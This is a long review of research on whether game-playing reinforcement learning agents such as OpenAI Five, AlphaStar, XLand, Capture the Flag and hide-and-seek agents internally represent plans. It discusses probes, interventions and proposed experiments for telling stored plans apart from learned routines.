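Raiman and colleagues infer plans from the decoders and also from the agent's consistent play over long stretches of a game. The agent played consistently even though training sent errors back through only 2.1 seconds at a time.

In a 2018 post about an earlier version of the system, OpenAI reported that its agents gave up gold they could have collected immediately in order to gather and attack towers, as professional players do. The company took this behaviour as support for its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

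Later experiments give this belief some support. Berner and colleagues measured the reward horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step in seconds and γ is the agent's own discount factor, not the decoders'. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the starting agent improved up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though with diminishing returns. The final OpenAI Five used 14 minutes.

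Training can account for distant rewards even when gradients reach back only a short time, because the value function estimates future reward. Suppose a character stops collecting gold and joins its teammates near a tower that will fall three minutes later. If the value estimate rises when the character joins them, training makes joining more likely, without waiting for the tower to fall or sending errors back through three minutes of memory. The same process can favour staying with the group at each later step. The policy may learn a series of choices that fit together over minutes, each prompted by the situation at the time.

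The short gradients give some reason to expect the LSTM to store forecasts rather than plans, because they directly train it to keep information that helps within the next 16 steps. A forecast that a tower will fall helps immediately by improving the current value estimate, whereas a decision about what to do in a minute may have no effect until then. This argument is only suggestive, because a stored plan could also improve the value estimate, and training might preserve it for that reason.

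### Five forecasts from nearly the same input

In several attacks in the first OG game, the decoders for all five characters predicted that their character would take part, and all five did. This could look like a shared plan. In a few other cases, the decoders predicted that one or two characters would not take part, and those characters turned out to be busy elsewhere on the map.

The predictions could agree because five copies of one network receive nearly identical inputs, which could also explain the team's coordinated play. The few inputs that differ include each unit's distance from the character, the terrain around the character, the character's previous action and whether it is attacking or under attack. The predictions could differ because of position, since a character on the far side of the map is unlikely to arrive in time.

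The copies also exchange a little information before their observations reach the LSTMs. The system compares the first quarter of the processed input across the five copies and gives each copy the largest value at every position. Berner and colleagues added this step so that each copy could respond to inputs that only another copy receives. The shared values might include information about a teammate's last action, but they do not include the teammate's hidden state. A decision stored only in one character's LSTM would therefore have to affect that character's actions before the other copies could respond to it.

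Changing one copy's hidden state would test for this kind of coordination. If the altered character headed for a different tower and the other copies' predictions changed only after it moved, those copies would be reacting to its behaviour. Agreement before anyone moved would still be ambiguous, because the copies could all have reached it separately from the same information.

### Better players and better predictions in football

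Liu and colleagues also used linear probes to test whether hidden states predict the future. They suspected that better football agents, like better human athletes, are better at anticipating how a game will develop. They first took five agents from their best population, with Elo ratings from 800 to 1250. Under the usual Elo formula, the highest-rated agent should score about 93% against the lowest-rated. They trained probes to predict future values of the game features, averaged the accuracy over all the features and fitted a line relating this average to Elo.

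They then compared the top three agents from each of four populations trained in different ways. Both comparisons covered several prediction horizons, and in both the stronger agents' hidden states predicted future features more accurately.

The correlation is consistent with good players looking ahead, but it has other possible causes. Many football features change slowly. If the ball is in one half now, it will probably still be there a moment later, so a decoder will also predict the near future better from a hidden state that represents the present more clearly. Stronger agents may also play more predictable football because they fall less often and control the ball more reliably. The study's raw-observation baseline covers only present features, so it cannot show how much of the advantage comes from the hidden state.

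Comparing populations is also complicated because they differ in basic movement as well as in any ability to anticipate. Agents trained without practice drills learned to roll along the floor or push the ball with their hands, and those trained only on goals scored and conceded could not get up after a fall. A correlation across populations is therefore weak evidence that foresight made the better agents better.

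Some of the features would be more relevant to plans than others. For example, Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting whether an agent's kick will result in a goal or a pass requires a representation of the consequences of the agent's own actions. An average over all features doesn't show how well the probes did on such cases. Even if a probe accurately predicted a goal, researchers would need a further test to show whether the agent used that prediction when it chose the kick.

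#### A forecast that cannot choose the pass

Another football experiment shows how a forecast can accompany a sensible action without controlling it. Liu and colleagues set up five-second games in which one player had the ball deep in its own half, a teammate stood on the left or right wing, and two defenders stood near the centre. After 80 billion training steps, the player with the ball scored 60% on a measure of kicking towards the teammate's side, where 50% means no preference.

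Liu and colleagues also varied the ball's initial velocity and looked at the agents' estimates of future reward from scoring. These estimates tended to be higher when the ball was travelling towards the teammate's wing, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, although the correlation had been negative for roughly the first ten hours of training. They infer that the agents understand the benefit of kicking towards a teammate and can act on it.

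But these estimates come from the football agents' separate value network, which isn't used to choose actions during a match. Its forecasts may have helped the policy learn to pass during training, but they can't cause a pass in a particular match. To show that the player predicts the benefit of a pass when it kicks, the researchers would have to find a similar forecast in the policy's LSTM and test whether changing it affects the player's passing.

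### The built-in forecast in the FTW agent

In the Capture the Flag agent, by contrast, a forecast is part of the calculation that produces the actions. Jaderberg and colleagues gave the FTW agent a list of internal numbers, z, from which it computes its action probabilities. The fast LSTM produces a probability distribution Q for z at every step. The slow LSTM's prediction of z for the next 5 to 19 steps is another distribution, P, called the prior. Training increases

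E_Q[R_t] − D_KL(Q ‖ P)

where the first term is the expected return and the second is the penalty for departing from the prior. If both distributions have the same width for one of the numbers in z, and their centres are d widths apart, the penalty for that number is d²/2. A difference of one width costs 0.5 and a difference of three costs 4.5, so the fast LSTM can make small corrections cheaply but needs a good reason for large ones. An evolutionary process adjusted the overall weight of the penalty.

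The prior also affects the agent during a match, because the fast LSTM receives the centre and width of P as inputs. The agent's next actions follow from the variable that P describes, and training pushes those actions to agree with P. Over that short interval, P comes close to a plan representation in the minimal sense. None of the forecasts decoded from OpenAI Five has been shown to influence the agent in this way.

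The slow LSTM's output stays fixed between updates, so the prior P is the same distribution for every step in the interval and does not specify a sequence of actions. It can encourage a general way of moving, such as continuing to turn left, but the fast LSTM determines the details as new images arrive. The slow LSTM computes P directly from its memory and the fast LSTM's hidden state, without comparing the outcomes of different actions.

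The slow LSTM could in principle keep a longer plan in its memory across updates. Jaderberg and colleagues mapped the situations in which the two distributions diverge (they call this divergence the agent's "surprise"), but they did not test whether the slow LSTM's memory predicts a choice made many updates later. Researchers could test this by decoding the agent's next destination from the slow LSTM while the agent is still in its own base, then altering that memory and checking whether the agent goes somewhere else.

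## Agents that are given a goal or strategy as an input

Researchers who probe an agent for goals usually have to guess what those goals might be. AlphaStar can receive a strategy as an input, and the agents DeepMind later trained in an environment called XLand always receive a goal, so researchers have less to guess. A supplied goal makes probes harder to interpret, because they may recover only what the researchers put in. But it also allows a new kind of experiment, in which researchers change the goal during a match and see what else changes.

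### AlphaStar's strategy statistic

Vinyals and colleagues write AlphaStar's policy as

π(a_t | s_t, z)

where a_t is the next action, s_t is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the match, and z summarises a strategy from a recorded human game. One part of z is the build order, a list of the first 20 units and buildings the player made. The other part, the cumulative statistics, records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game.

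The purpose of z is to make the agent try strategies it would be unlikely to discover by itself. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds air units, so reinforcement learning discourages building them before the agent has learned to use them well. Giving the agent a z from a game with air units, and rewarding it for following that z, encourages it to keep building them.

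During the imitation stage, z came from the same game that the network was learning to copy. It therefore gave the network information about what the player would go on to do, including upgrades that might appear much later. The researchers set z to zero 10% of the time, so the network also learned to play without it.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers drew z at random from human games. The reward for following the build order depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one build order into the other. If z begins with A, B, C, D and the agent builds A, C, D, the distance is 1, because inserting B makes the lists match. For the cumulative statistics, they used the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. Each type of reward was active with 25% probability. They also trained the agent without z, leaving it free to choose its own strategy.

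To measure what the human data contributed, they trained agents on a single map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the game's three races. These are the agents' Elo ratings:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from the imitating network | 1400 |
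| The same, plus z | 1540 |

Under the rating formula that Vinyals and colleagues use, the 140 points gained from z correspond to winning about 64% of games against the agent without it. The penalty added 380 points, which correspond to about 83%.

These results show that z improves training, but not what the network does with z during a match. AlphaStar played without z in the online matches that placed it above 99.8% of ranked human players, so its consistent play in those matches did not come from a strategy supplied at the start.

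The researchers also trained a set of opponents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as building flying units early, by fixing z for each. This confirms that training with z can produce a chosen strategy. But since z stayed the same throughout an opponent's training, the opponent could have learned the strategy in its weights and might have played the same way if z had changed.

### How a probe can recover the input

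*TacticCraft* (2025) describes a later StarCraft II agent that receives the opening build order through its scalar encoder, which also processes resource counts and game time. AlphaStar also has a scalar encoder, which feeds its LSTM. If z enters AlphaStar the same way, the LSTM's hidden state receives information about the strategy at every step.

Suppose AlphaStar has built eight of the 20 items in z, and a probe of its hidden state correctly predicts that the fifteenth will be a building that produces air units. The probe has predicted the agent's action well in advance, as the OpenAI Five decoders appeared to do, but the network may only have copied that item from z into its hidden state.

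The observation baseline for AlphaStar must therefore include z. In the notation of the maze example, the quantity of interest becomes I(c; h | o, a, z). Suppose the agent chooses between air and ground units equally often overall and does what z specifies in 90% of matches. Reading the answer from z gives 90% accuracy, so a probe with the same accuracy is no improvement on this baseline. Knowing z leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the choice, so the hidden state can add at most 0.47 bits of information, or none if the agent always follows z.

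If a copy of z in the hidden state helped cause the agent's later actions, it would still be a plan representation in the minimal sense. But a human player devised that plan, and the training system picked it at random. To show that AlphaStar does some of its own planning, researchers would need to find something that z does not provide, such as a decision about where to put a building or a change of strategy when the opponent makes the original one unworkable.

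Matches without z are better for finding a strategy that the agent has chosen. Vinyals and colleagues report that their imitation-trained agents varied their play from game to game. If two games begin identically and then diverge, predicting the difference with a probe before it appears in the observations would be evidence that the agent had stored a choice. But there may be no stored choice to find, because AlphaStar samples each action from a probability distribution. Its strategy could depend on which building it happens to draw, with nothing in its memory favouring that building beforehand.

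An input can also steer an agent without specifying a goal or a plan. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), the network learns from recorded games and receives the rating of the player it is imitating. Changing this number after training changes how well the agent plays. A probe could probably recover the rating from the hidden state, and changing it there might alter the agent's play, but the rating is not an outcome the agent is trying to bring about.

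### What is known about AlphaStar's internal activity

In January 2019, DeepMind published an animation of AlphaStar's second game against the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It showed the agent's raw input, the network's activations, the agent's predicted outcome, and some of the actions it was considering, such as where to click and what to build. DeepMind did not report any measurements of what the activations encoded.

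The displays do not show that the agent had a plan. AlphaStar assigns probabilities to many possible actions at every step, so several "considered actions" may just be alternatives for the next move. The predicted outcome comes from a value function, and Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar does not need its value functions after training, so the prediction could change without affecting the agent's play.

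DeepMind's post also makes a stronger claim, that after every frame the network predicts "the expected sequence of actions for the rest of the game". That would be a complete plan, but it does not match the published design. The same post describes the network's output as a sequence of instructions that make up one action. In the later paper, these instructions specify the type of action, the units that carry it out, the target and the delay before the next observation. The network produces them in order, but together they describe only the current move.

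The later paper analyses AlphaStar's ratings, reaction times, opponents and choice of units, but not its internal activity. A limited search found no quantitative probe study that followed up the 2019 displays or examined any later StarCraft II agent.

Some later work compares agents' behaviour instead. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) contrasts AlphaStar with a language-model agent in a section on "policy interpretability". In one example, AlphaStar built no defences before a type of enemy unit called the Oracle attacked its base, while the language-model agent prepared for such threats. The paper concludes that AlphaStar failed to recognise the danger. AlphaStar may instead have predicted the attack without this affecting what it built, or it may have learned that defences usually use more resources than they save. A probe for an approaching attack could help distinguish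 these explanations.

The same paper criticises AlphaStar for often keeping to a fixed combination of units when the situation changes. An agent that stored a plan and failed to revise it would behave this way, but so would an agent with a habit of building those units.

### Goals as inputs in XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents on a huge range of games in three-dimensional worlds containing coloured objects, ramps and up to three players. Each player receives its own goal but not the other players' goals. A goal consists of relations that must be true or false, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black pyramid is on the orange floor". A goal may have several options, each a combination of relations, and the player receives a reward of 1 for every step at which at least one option is satisfied.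 An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a summary for general readers, describes the goal as text, but the network receives it as a table of numbers, along with codes that identify the relations. In the table, 1 means a relation must be true, −1 means it must be false, and 0 means it does not matter.

The agent's LSTM receives images and information about any object the agent is holding, but never the goal. The hidden state may still contain information about the goal, because an agent that must reach a purple cube tends to walk towards it, and the LSTM receives the resulting images. A probe might therefore identify the goal from the agent's recent behaviour.

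#### Estimating the value of each option

The goal enters after the LSTM, in a component called the goal-attention module. For a goal with k options, the module makes k + 1 calculations, one for the whole goal (i = 0) and one for each option. In simplified notation,

u_i = attention(h, p, g_i)

v_i = f(u_i)

where h is the LSTM's output, p contains the network's predictions of which relations are currently true, and g_i encodes the goal or option. The attention calculation selects the parts of h that matter for g_i. The number v_i estimates how much reward the agent would receive if it pursued g_i for the rest of the episode. The module then combines the results:

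u = Σ_i α_i·u_i, with α_i = exp(v_i / 0.1) / Σ_j exp(v_j / 0.1)

The agent computes its action probabilities from u, so options with higher estimated values have more influence. For example, suppose the whole goal and option 1 both have a value of 0.5 and option 2 has a value of 0.3. Option 1 then receives 47% of the weight. If the agent finds an object that raises option 1's value to 0.8, that option's share rises to 95%.

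This comes closer to Ngo and colleagues' definition of planning than anything known about AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because the network uses predictions of reward to select its behaviour. But the designers built the comparison into the network and supplied the options. The network also learned to estimate each option's value without working through the steps that would satisfy the option.

The comparison may also matter less than one would expect from the formula. A goal with several options cannot be worth less to a perfect player than its best option, because extra options only add ways to earn reward. Stooke and colleagues trained the network to follow this rule, and its estimates did so about 90% of the time for goals with two or three options. In those cases, the whole goal has the highest value and receives the largest weight. Training also pushes the whole-goal result u_0 towards the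 combined result u. Much of the choice between options may therefore happen inside the calculation of u_0, where it is harder to inspect.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere, among other options. Before the agent saw the sphere, its estimate for the whole goal was close to its estimate for the orange floor. The sphere came into view about 2.5 seconds into the episode, and the estimate for the sphere option rose sharply. The agent then took the pyramid to the sphere. The paper describes this as "hinting at intentional decisions", while DeepMind says in its summary that intentionality is hard to pinpoint and that the agents' behaviours often appear accidental.

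The estimates in this example respond sensibly to new information, but the rise in the sphere option's value may not have caused the change of direction, because the whole-goal calculation also received the new information. Researchers could test this by holding that option's value low when the sphere appears and checking whether the agent still goes to it.

### What XLand's internal states contained

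Stooke and colleagues recorded activity from 30,000 episodes and analysed it with Kohonen networks, also called self-organising maps. A Kohonen network represents the data with typical activation patterns arranged on a disc. For each recorded activation, fitting moves the closest pattern and its neighbours on the disc towards that activation. The researchers fitted separate maps for the agent's LSTM, its encoding of the goal, and the output of its goal-attention module.

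They then used each map as a classifier. For a property such as "the agent is holding an object", they calculated the share of activations closest to each pattern for which the property was true. The classifier predicted the property wherever this share exceeded a threshold, which they chose to maximise balanced accuracy. If the accuracy reached 80%, they counted the property as present.

The outputs of the LSTM and the goal-attention module both indicated whether it was early in the episode and whether the agent was holding an object. The goal encoding contained neither property, but it did contain the number of options in the goal, which was absent from the goal-attention module's output. The researchers suggest that the later stages no longer need this number.

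The maps also showed whether the agent was currently earning reward. This is informative because the policy never receives the reward as an input, so the network must infer it from the images and the goal. However, training explicitly taught the network to predict which of the goal's relations were true, and those relations determine the reward. Estimating future reward also depends on whether the agent is already earning it, since the reward continues while the goal is satisfied. The finding is good evidence of a state feature that depends on the goal, but such a feature need not direct the agent towards anything.

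The goal encoding also distinguished between situations where one relation still had to change before the agent could earn reward and situations where several did. This finding is more closely related to goals, since the distinction measures progress towards the supplied goal. Again, the network had most of the information it needed, because it received the goal and had learned to predict which relations were true.

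None of the maps showed whether the network had correctly evaluated all the relations in the goal, including those in options the agent might not be pursuing. Stooke and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent attends mainly to its current option. This is weak evidence, because fitting a Kohonen network does not use the property's labels, so the map may miss information that varies little compared with everything else. A linear probe trained on the property could still find it.

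The analysis does not test whether the agent uses the information that the maps reveal. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) uses interventions to test this for a Sokoban agent. An equivalent test in XLand would alter the "earning reward" pattern in the agent's network. If the agent uses that pattern, an agent that is standing still to keep its reward should start moving again when the pattern is changed to indicate that the reward has stopped.

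### Changing the goal during an episode

Stooke and colleagues tested what happens when the goal changes partway through an episode. They chose 500 tasks with simple, single-relation goals and extended the episodes to one and a half times their normal length. The agent had one goal for the first third and another for the rest, while the other players did nothing. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test but reset the agent's memory when the goal changed. The agent scored almost the same on the second goal with or without the reset, although its training had never included a change of goal.

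The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the goal it currently receives, and memory from the first goal does not noticeably interfere. The network's design helps explain this, because the LSTM does not receive the goal and so has no direct record of the old one, while the goal-attention module reads the new one at the next step. The agent that kept its memory did no better, even though it had spent 450 steps in the same world and could have learned where things were. Perhaps the tasks were too easy for this to help, or remembering the world helped about as much as carrying over the earlier behaviour hurt.

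The researchers compared only scores, so the experiment does not show how the hidden state changed or how the agent pursued either goal. A network could learn a separate habit for each relation, such as "approach the purple cube", and switch habits when the goal changed.

In one test, a purple pyramid stood on a higher floor with no ramp leading to it, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor. It then froze the slab, its estimate of future reward rose, and it walked up. Freezing the slab may show that the agent recognised a useful position, but the slab seems to have landed there by chance. The agents failed on tasks that required several ramps. They also fell into chasms they could not escape, a danger they had never met in training. An agent that could use general knowledge of the world to predict the consequences of a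 fall should have avoided at least some of these chasms.

### Why Capture the Flag's rewards are different

The reward table in Capture the Flag also differs from agent to agent, but it does not work like XLand's goals. Jaderberg and colleagues define an agent's internal reward as

r_t = w(ρ_t)

where ρ_t represents the game points at step t and w is the agent's table of 13 event rewards, which is part of its training objective.

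Only the previous step's reward reaches the network. If researchers changed the table's entry for a capture after training, the policy's weights would stay the same, and the agent would just receive a different reward after its next capture. In XLand, by contrast, changing the goal from "hold the purple sphere" to "hold the yellow sphere" immediately changes the calculation that produces the agent's actions.

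| Agent | What specifies the aim | What the trained network receives | Result of a change during a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | A human strategy, z, together with the reward for winning | z, or zeros when it plays without a strategy | Not reported by Vinyals and colleagues |
| XLand agent | A goal made up of relations | The goal, at every step | Score almost equal to that of an agent with its memory reset |
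| FTW agent | A table of 13 event rewards | The previous step's reward | Changing the table cannot directly change the policy |

Researchers could still use the reward input for a smaller experiment, in which they give the agent the reward for "Teammate picked up the flag" when nobody has picked it up. If the neuron that follows the teammate's flag became active, the reward would be one of its sources of information. This would help explain how the agent detects the event, but not whether it wants the event to happen.

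### Separating a stored strategy from a supplied one

An experiment on AlphaStar could use two strategies, A and B, that share their first eight items and then diverge. A researcher would give the agent strategy A as its input z, then change z to strategy B once the agent had built those eight items. If the agent then built B's remaining items, z would still be affecting its behaviour. A probe could show whether the hidden state changed as soon as z did or only when the agent began to act differently.

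Setting z to zero at the same point would test the agent's memory, because the agent could not infer its strategy from the eight items already built. If it still completed strategy A more often than it would have if it had never received z, its hidden state must have retained something about A. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because losing z mid-match might be unlike anything in training.

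The researcher could also make the input and the memory conflict by keeping z at A and replacing the hidden state with one saved at the same point in a match with B. If the agent then built A's items, that would suggest that it relies on its input at every step. If it built B's items, that would show that its memory can override the input. Neither result would show that AlphaStar can devise a strategy, since both A and B came from human players.

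Researchers could use XLand to look for subgoals that the agent isn't given. If the goal is to be near a pyramid on a higher floor, the input includes the pyramid but not the slab that could serve as a ramp. Researchers could check whether the agent's internal state represents the slab's final position before the agent moves it there, and whether changing that representation makes the agent put the slab somewhere else. If the representation is a subgoal, it should disappear when the goal is changed to one on the lower floor, even though the slab and the upper floor are still in view.

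## Hide-and-seek: behaviour that looks planned, and tests of what was learned

The hide-and-seek agents receive no goal or strategy as an input, but some of their behaviour looks planned. For the first 96 steps of each match, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward. Trained hiders use this time to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them there and build a shelter out of boxes. Locking a ramp has no immediate benefit for the hiders, but it later stops the seekers from using the ramp to climb into the shelter.

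### Six stages of strategy

Baker and colleagues identified six stages in the agents' behaviour. The table gives the approximate number of training matches before each one appeared.

| Stage | New behaviour | Matches so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase hiders, who run away | From early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
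| Ramp use | Seekers push ramps up to the shelter and climb in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Box surfing works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent grab the box it is standing on and still push itself along, moving the box with it. In its account of the project, OpenAI writes that it did not know the environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

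Hiders also seem to share the work. Baker and colleagues found that hiders locked 25% more boxes in total in games with two hiders than in games with one, and 36% more in games with three. On average, each hider in a pair therefore locked about 63% as many boxes as a hider working alone, and each hider in a trio locked about 45% as many.

These figures show that extra hiders contribute, but not that the hiders agree on who does what. If every hider went to the nearest unlocked box, two hiders would usually lock more boxes than one in the same time, and the gain would shrink as they ran out of boxes. A better test of coordination would be whether hiders that can see each other head for the same box less often than hiders that cannot.

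### How training could produce a routine

A hider could learn to lock ramps without ever predicting, during a match, what the seekers will do with them. As with OpenAI Five's attacks on towers, the value estimate could supply the foresight during training. Training compares this estimate before and after each step:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A positive δ_t makes the action more likely. Baker and colleagues used γ = 0.998, so a reward 100 steps away keeps 82% of its value.

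Suppose the value estimate is 20 before a hider locks a ramp and 24 afterwards, because in earlier matches hiders stayed hidden longer when the ramps were locked. The reward for that step is 0, so δ_t = 0 + 0.998 × 24 − 20 ≈ 3.95. Because δ_t is positive, training immediately makes locking more likely, and it can then strengthen the steps that lead up to it, such as grabbing the ramp. After enough matches, the policy may need only a set of responses such as "if a ramp is loose, take it to the edge and lock it".

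Baker and colleagues trained the agents' memory on stretches of 10 steps, about a tenth of the preparation phase. As with OpenAI Five, whose gradients also covered short stretches of play, this makes long-lasting plans less likely but does not rule them out.

The order of the stages also fits a learned routine. Hiders began to lock ramps only after seekers had started to use them, and began to lock every box only after seekers had learned to surf on boxes. An agent that could predict from the game's physics how an opponent might use a ramp could have locked it earlier. Seekers played about 270 million matches, or 65 billion time steps, between the emergence of ramp defence and box surfing, which looks more like trial and error than foresight.

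However, a hider could learn from defeats that ramps are dangerous and then use that knowledge to look ahead in each new match. The training history shows where the knowledge came from, but not how the trained network uses it.

The routine cannot be a fixed sequence of movements, because the positions of the walls, boxes and ramps vary from match to match. Baker and colleagues found that fewer stages emerged when they reduced this variation. Varied training seems to favour rules that work in many layouts. These rules can look like planning because they produce a sensible response to each layout.

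### Situations that would tell the two apart

A useful test would use a layout unlike any from training, in which the habitual response is the wrong one. For example, the seekers could start in a walled room with one doorway and the only ramp outside. The hider has time to block the doorway with a box or lock the ramp, but not both. Blocking the doorway would trap the seekers for the whole match and keep them from reaching the ramp. A hider that compares consequences should block the doorway, whereas one that always deals with ramps first would lock the ramp and let the seekers out.

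In a second version, the ramp would stand inside the room, where the seekers could use it to climb over the wall. Blocking the doorway would no longer be enough, so the hider should remove the ramp first. Researchers would need many layouts of both kinds, since a routine could get a few right by luck. They could also make the hider wait before it acts, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. If its choices improved while the scene stayed the same, its network would probably be doing more than matching the scene to a stored response.

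Baker and colleagues tested agents with extra hiders, ramps and boxes, but a hider that had simply learned to lock every loose ramp would also lock an extra one, so this test cannot show whether the agents plan or follow a learned routine. They also trained agents in versions of the game that contained food. Behaviour in those versions cannot show this either, because agents can learn a new routine when they are trained in a new version.

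### Counting boxes that have gone out of sight

Only one of Baker and colleagues' tests uses the agent's hidden state directly. In Object Counting, an agent is fixed in place while six boxes move to its left or right and pass out of view. A classifier receives the state of the agent's LSTM and predicts how many boxes, from zero to six, went to one side. As with the other probes, the agent's weights stay frozen.

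Once the boxes have gone, the agent's current observation no longer contains the answer, so the classifier has to rely on the agent's memory. The accuracy expected from guessing depends on how the boxes move. If each box is equally likely to go left or right, always answering that three went left would be right in 31% of trials. If all seven totals are equally common, that answer would be right in only 14%.

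Baker and colleagues compared the hide-and-seek agent with a frozen, randomly weighted network and with an agent trained by count-based exploration, which rewards reaching rarely visited states. The count-based agent had never played against opponents. The paper plots the accuracies without giving the numbers, and reports that the hide-and-seek agent did slightly worse than the count-based agent.

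Learning to win at hide-and-seek therefore gave the agent no advantage in this kind of memory over one that had only explored. The researchers also tested agents from different stages of training. The agents counted best in the first stage, when they only ran and chased, and got worse as they learned to build shelters and lock ramps. Among agents trained by count-based exploration, the more skilled ones also counted less well.

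A hider may have little use for the total number of boxes on each side. It needs the locations of particular boxes or ramps, and training could have kept those while discarding the total. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against planning. A good result would also have been weak evidence for planning, because the number of boxes that went left only describes what has already happened.

#### A more relevant probe

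A probe for plans would try to predict something the hider has not yet done, such as where it will eventually lock a ramp it has not yet touched. The observation baseline would have to include the whole layout, because a hider that always uses the nearest edge would be easy to predict without its hidden state.

The next step would be to change what the probe reads. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* uses a more precise intervention than the one Bush and colleagues used, which adds the probe's weights to the network's activity. It raises the probe's output to a chosen value α. If p is the list of probe weights and h the hidden state, one way to do this is

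h′ = h + (α − p·h)·p / ‖p‖²

which makes p·h′ equal to α exactly. The size of the change then depends on what the hidden state already contains. The study measures success as the share of cases in which the agent's action changes as the intervention predicts. In hide-and-seek, researchers could raise the output for "I will lock this ramp at the north edge" and check whether the hider takes the ramp there.

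### Fine-tuning on new tasks

Baker and colleagues also trained the agents further on four tasks. They kept most of the learned weights but replaced the final layers of the policy and value networks with new ones. The baselines were the agent trained by count-based exploration and a network that started from random weights.

| Task | What the agent must do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
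| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as the count-based agent, but slower learning |

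Shelter Construction is the most informative test, because the agent had already built shelters in millions of matches. If it had a general ability to work out how to enclose something, we would expect it to quickly learn to enclose a cylinder instead of itself. OpenAI writes that the agent has a "latent skill" for moving objects precisely but cannot use it in other contexts with only a little training.

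Baker and colleagues think this is because the agent's skills are "entangled" and hard to fine-tune. For example, the same weights may control both how and when a hider carries a box, so adjusting how it does so would also disturb when. They suggest that the gains on the other three tasks came from reusing features, such as an efficient way of representing objects, and that reusing whole skills is harder.

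This fits routines tied to one game better than a planner that can be given a new goal. But the test would be hard even for a planner. The XLand agent receives each new goal as an input, whereas the hide-and-seek agent has to discover from rewards that the task has changed. An agent that was good at planning to stay hidden might keep doing so, which could slow its learning of the new task. The new final layer also removed the connection between the agent's internal state and its actions, so any stored plan would at first have had no reliable effect on behaviour.

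### What later studies examined

Later work seems to have analysed only the behaviour of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, not their activations. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, used four of the released networks, which OpenAI had labelled running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 matches from each network, each with two hiders and two seekers and lasting 200 steps, and mixed the recordings together.

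Their method compresses each recording into one list of numbers for the joint behaviour of all four agents and another for each agent. It learns these lists by trying to reproduce the agents' actions from the game states. Although it does not receive OpenAI's labels, the rewards or any agent's hidden state, the recordings formed clusters that matched the labels well. The seekers from the running-and-chasing stage stood out most clearly, and fort building was slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use was.

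These clusters distinguish four networks with different weights, so they don't show that any one network switches between plans. The lists of numbers can't be evidence of foresight either, because the method processes each recording both forwards and backwards, so its description of what an agent was doing at step 20 already uses data from later steps, such as step 200.

Describing joint and individual behaviour separately could help researchers study the division of labour. In a simpler two-agent game, Omidshafiei and colleagues found a training run in which the pair repeatedly switched between two joint strategies. The individual descriptions showed that one agent had kept the same behaviour while the other kept changing. A change in one agent can therefore look like a joint decision.

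#### Probes in another game of hide-and-seek

*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) did probe activations, but in a different game with one trained hider and a scripted seeker. The hider sees a first-person image and tries to avoid capture for up to 1,000 steps. Its network has no recurrent memory, so it cannot carry a plan from one step to the next.

The researchers trained classifiers on the network's middle layers to predict whether the seeker was in the hider's view and whether the seeker could see the hider. The second prediction is more interesting because it requires information about another agent's point of view. They ran this second test on hiders trained under different conditions and compared each with an untrained network.

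| Hider | Average survival, in steps | Predicting whether the seeker can see it | Same, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 75% | 64% |
| Faster | 526 | 78% | 60% |
| Slower | 73 | 81% | 69% |
| Faces a less predictable seeker | 277 | 95% | 65% |
| Extra reward for staying unseen | 236 | 95% | 66% |
| Extra reward and faster | 406 | 63% | 60% |

The extra reward was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. A hider without it reached 95% against a less predictable seeker, and a fast hider with it scored only 63%, barely more than its untrained network did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a moderate disadvantage forces an agent to learn more about its surroundings, while a fast agent can escape without doing so.

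Their results suggest that an agent's success is not a reliable guide to what it knows internally. The fast hider with the extra reward survived longer than the two hiders for which the classifier scored 95%, even though the classifier could recover much less from the fast hider's network about whether it was visible. The same could be true of OpenAI's hiders, since their effective use of ramps does not show how much they represent about the seekers. Even the 95% scores concern only a feature of the current state, namely whether the seeker can see the hider.

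### Human opponents and preferred routes

Opponents can test an agent's behaviour by looking for patterns to exploit. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to play Capture the Flag as a team against two FTW agents, on a single complex map not used in training. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they talked to each other during matches to avoid those routes while capturing flags.

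The agents then played the same testers on maps that changed with every match. The agents won about 69% of these games, the testers won 25%, and 6.3% were draws. The agents' skill therefore did not depend on memorising particular maps, and the testers needed time on one map to learn the agents' habits and gain their advantage.

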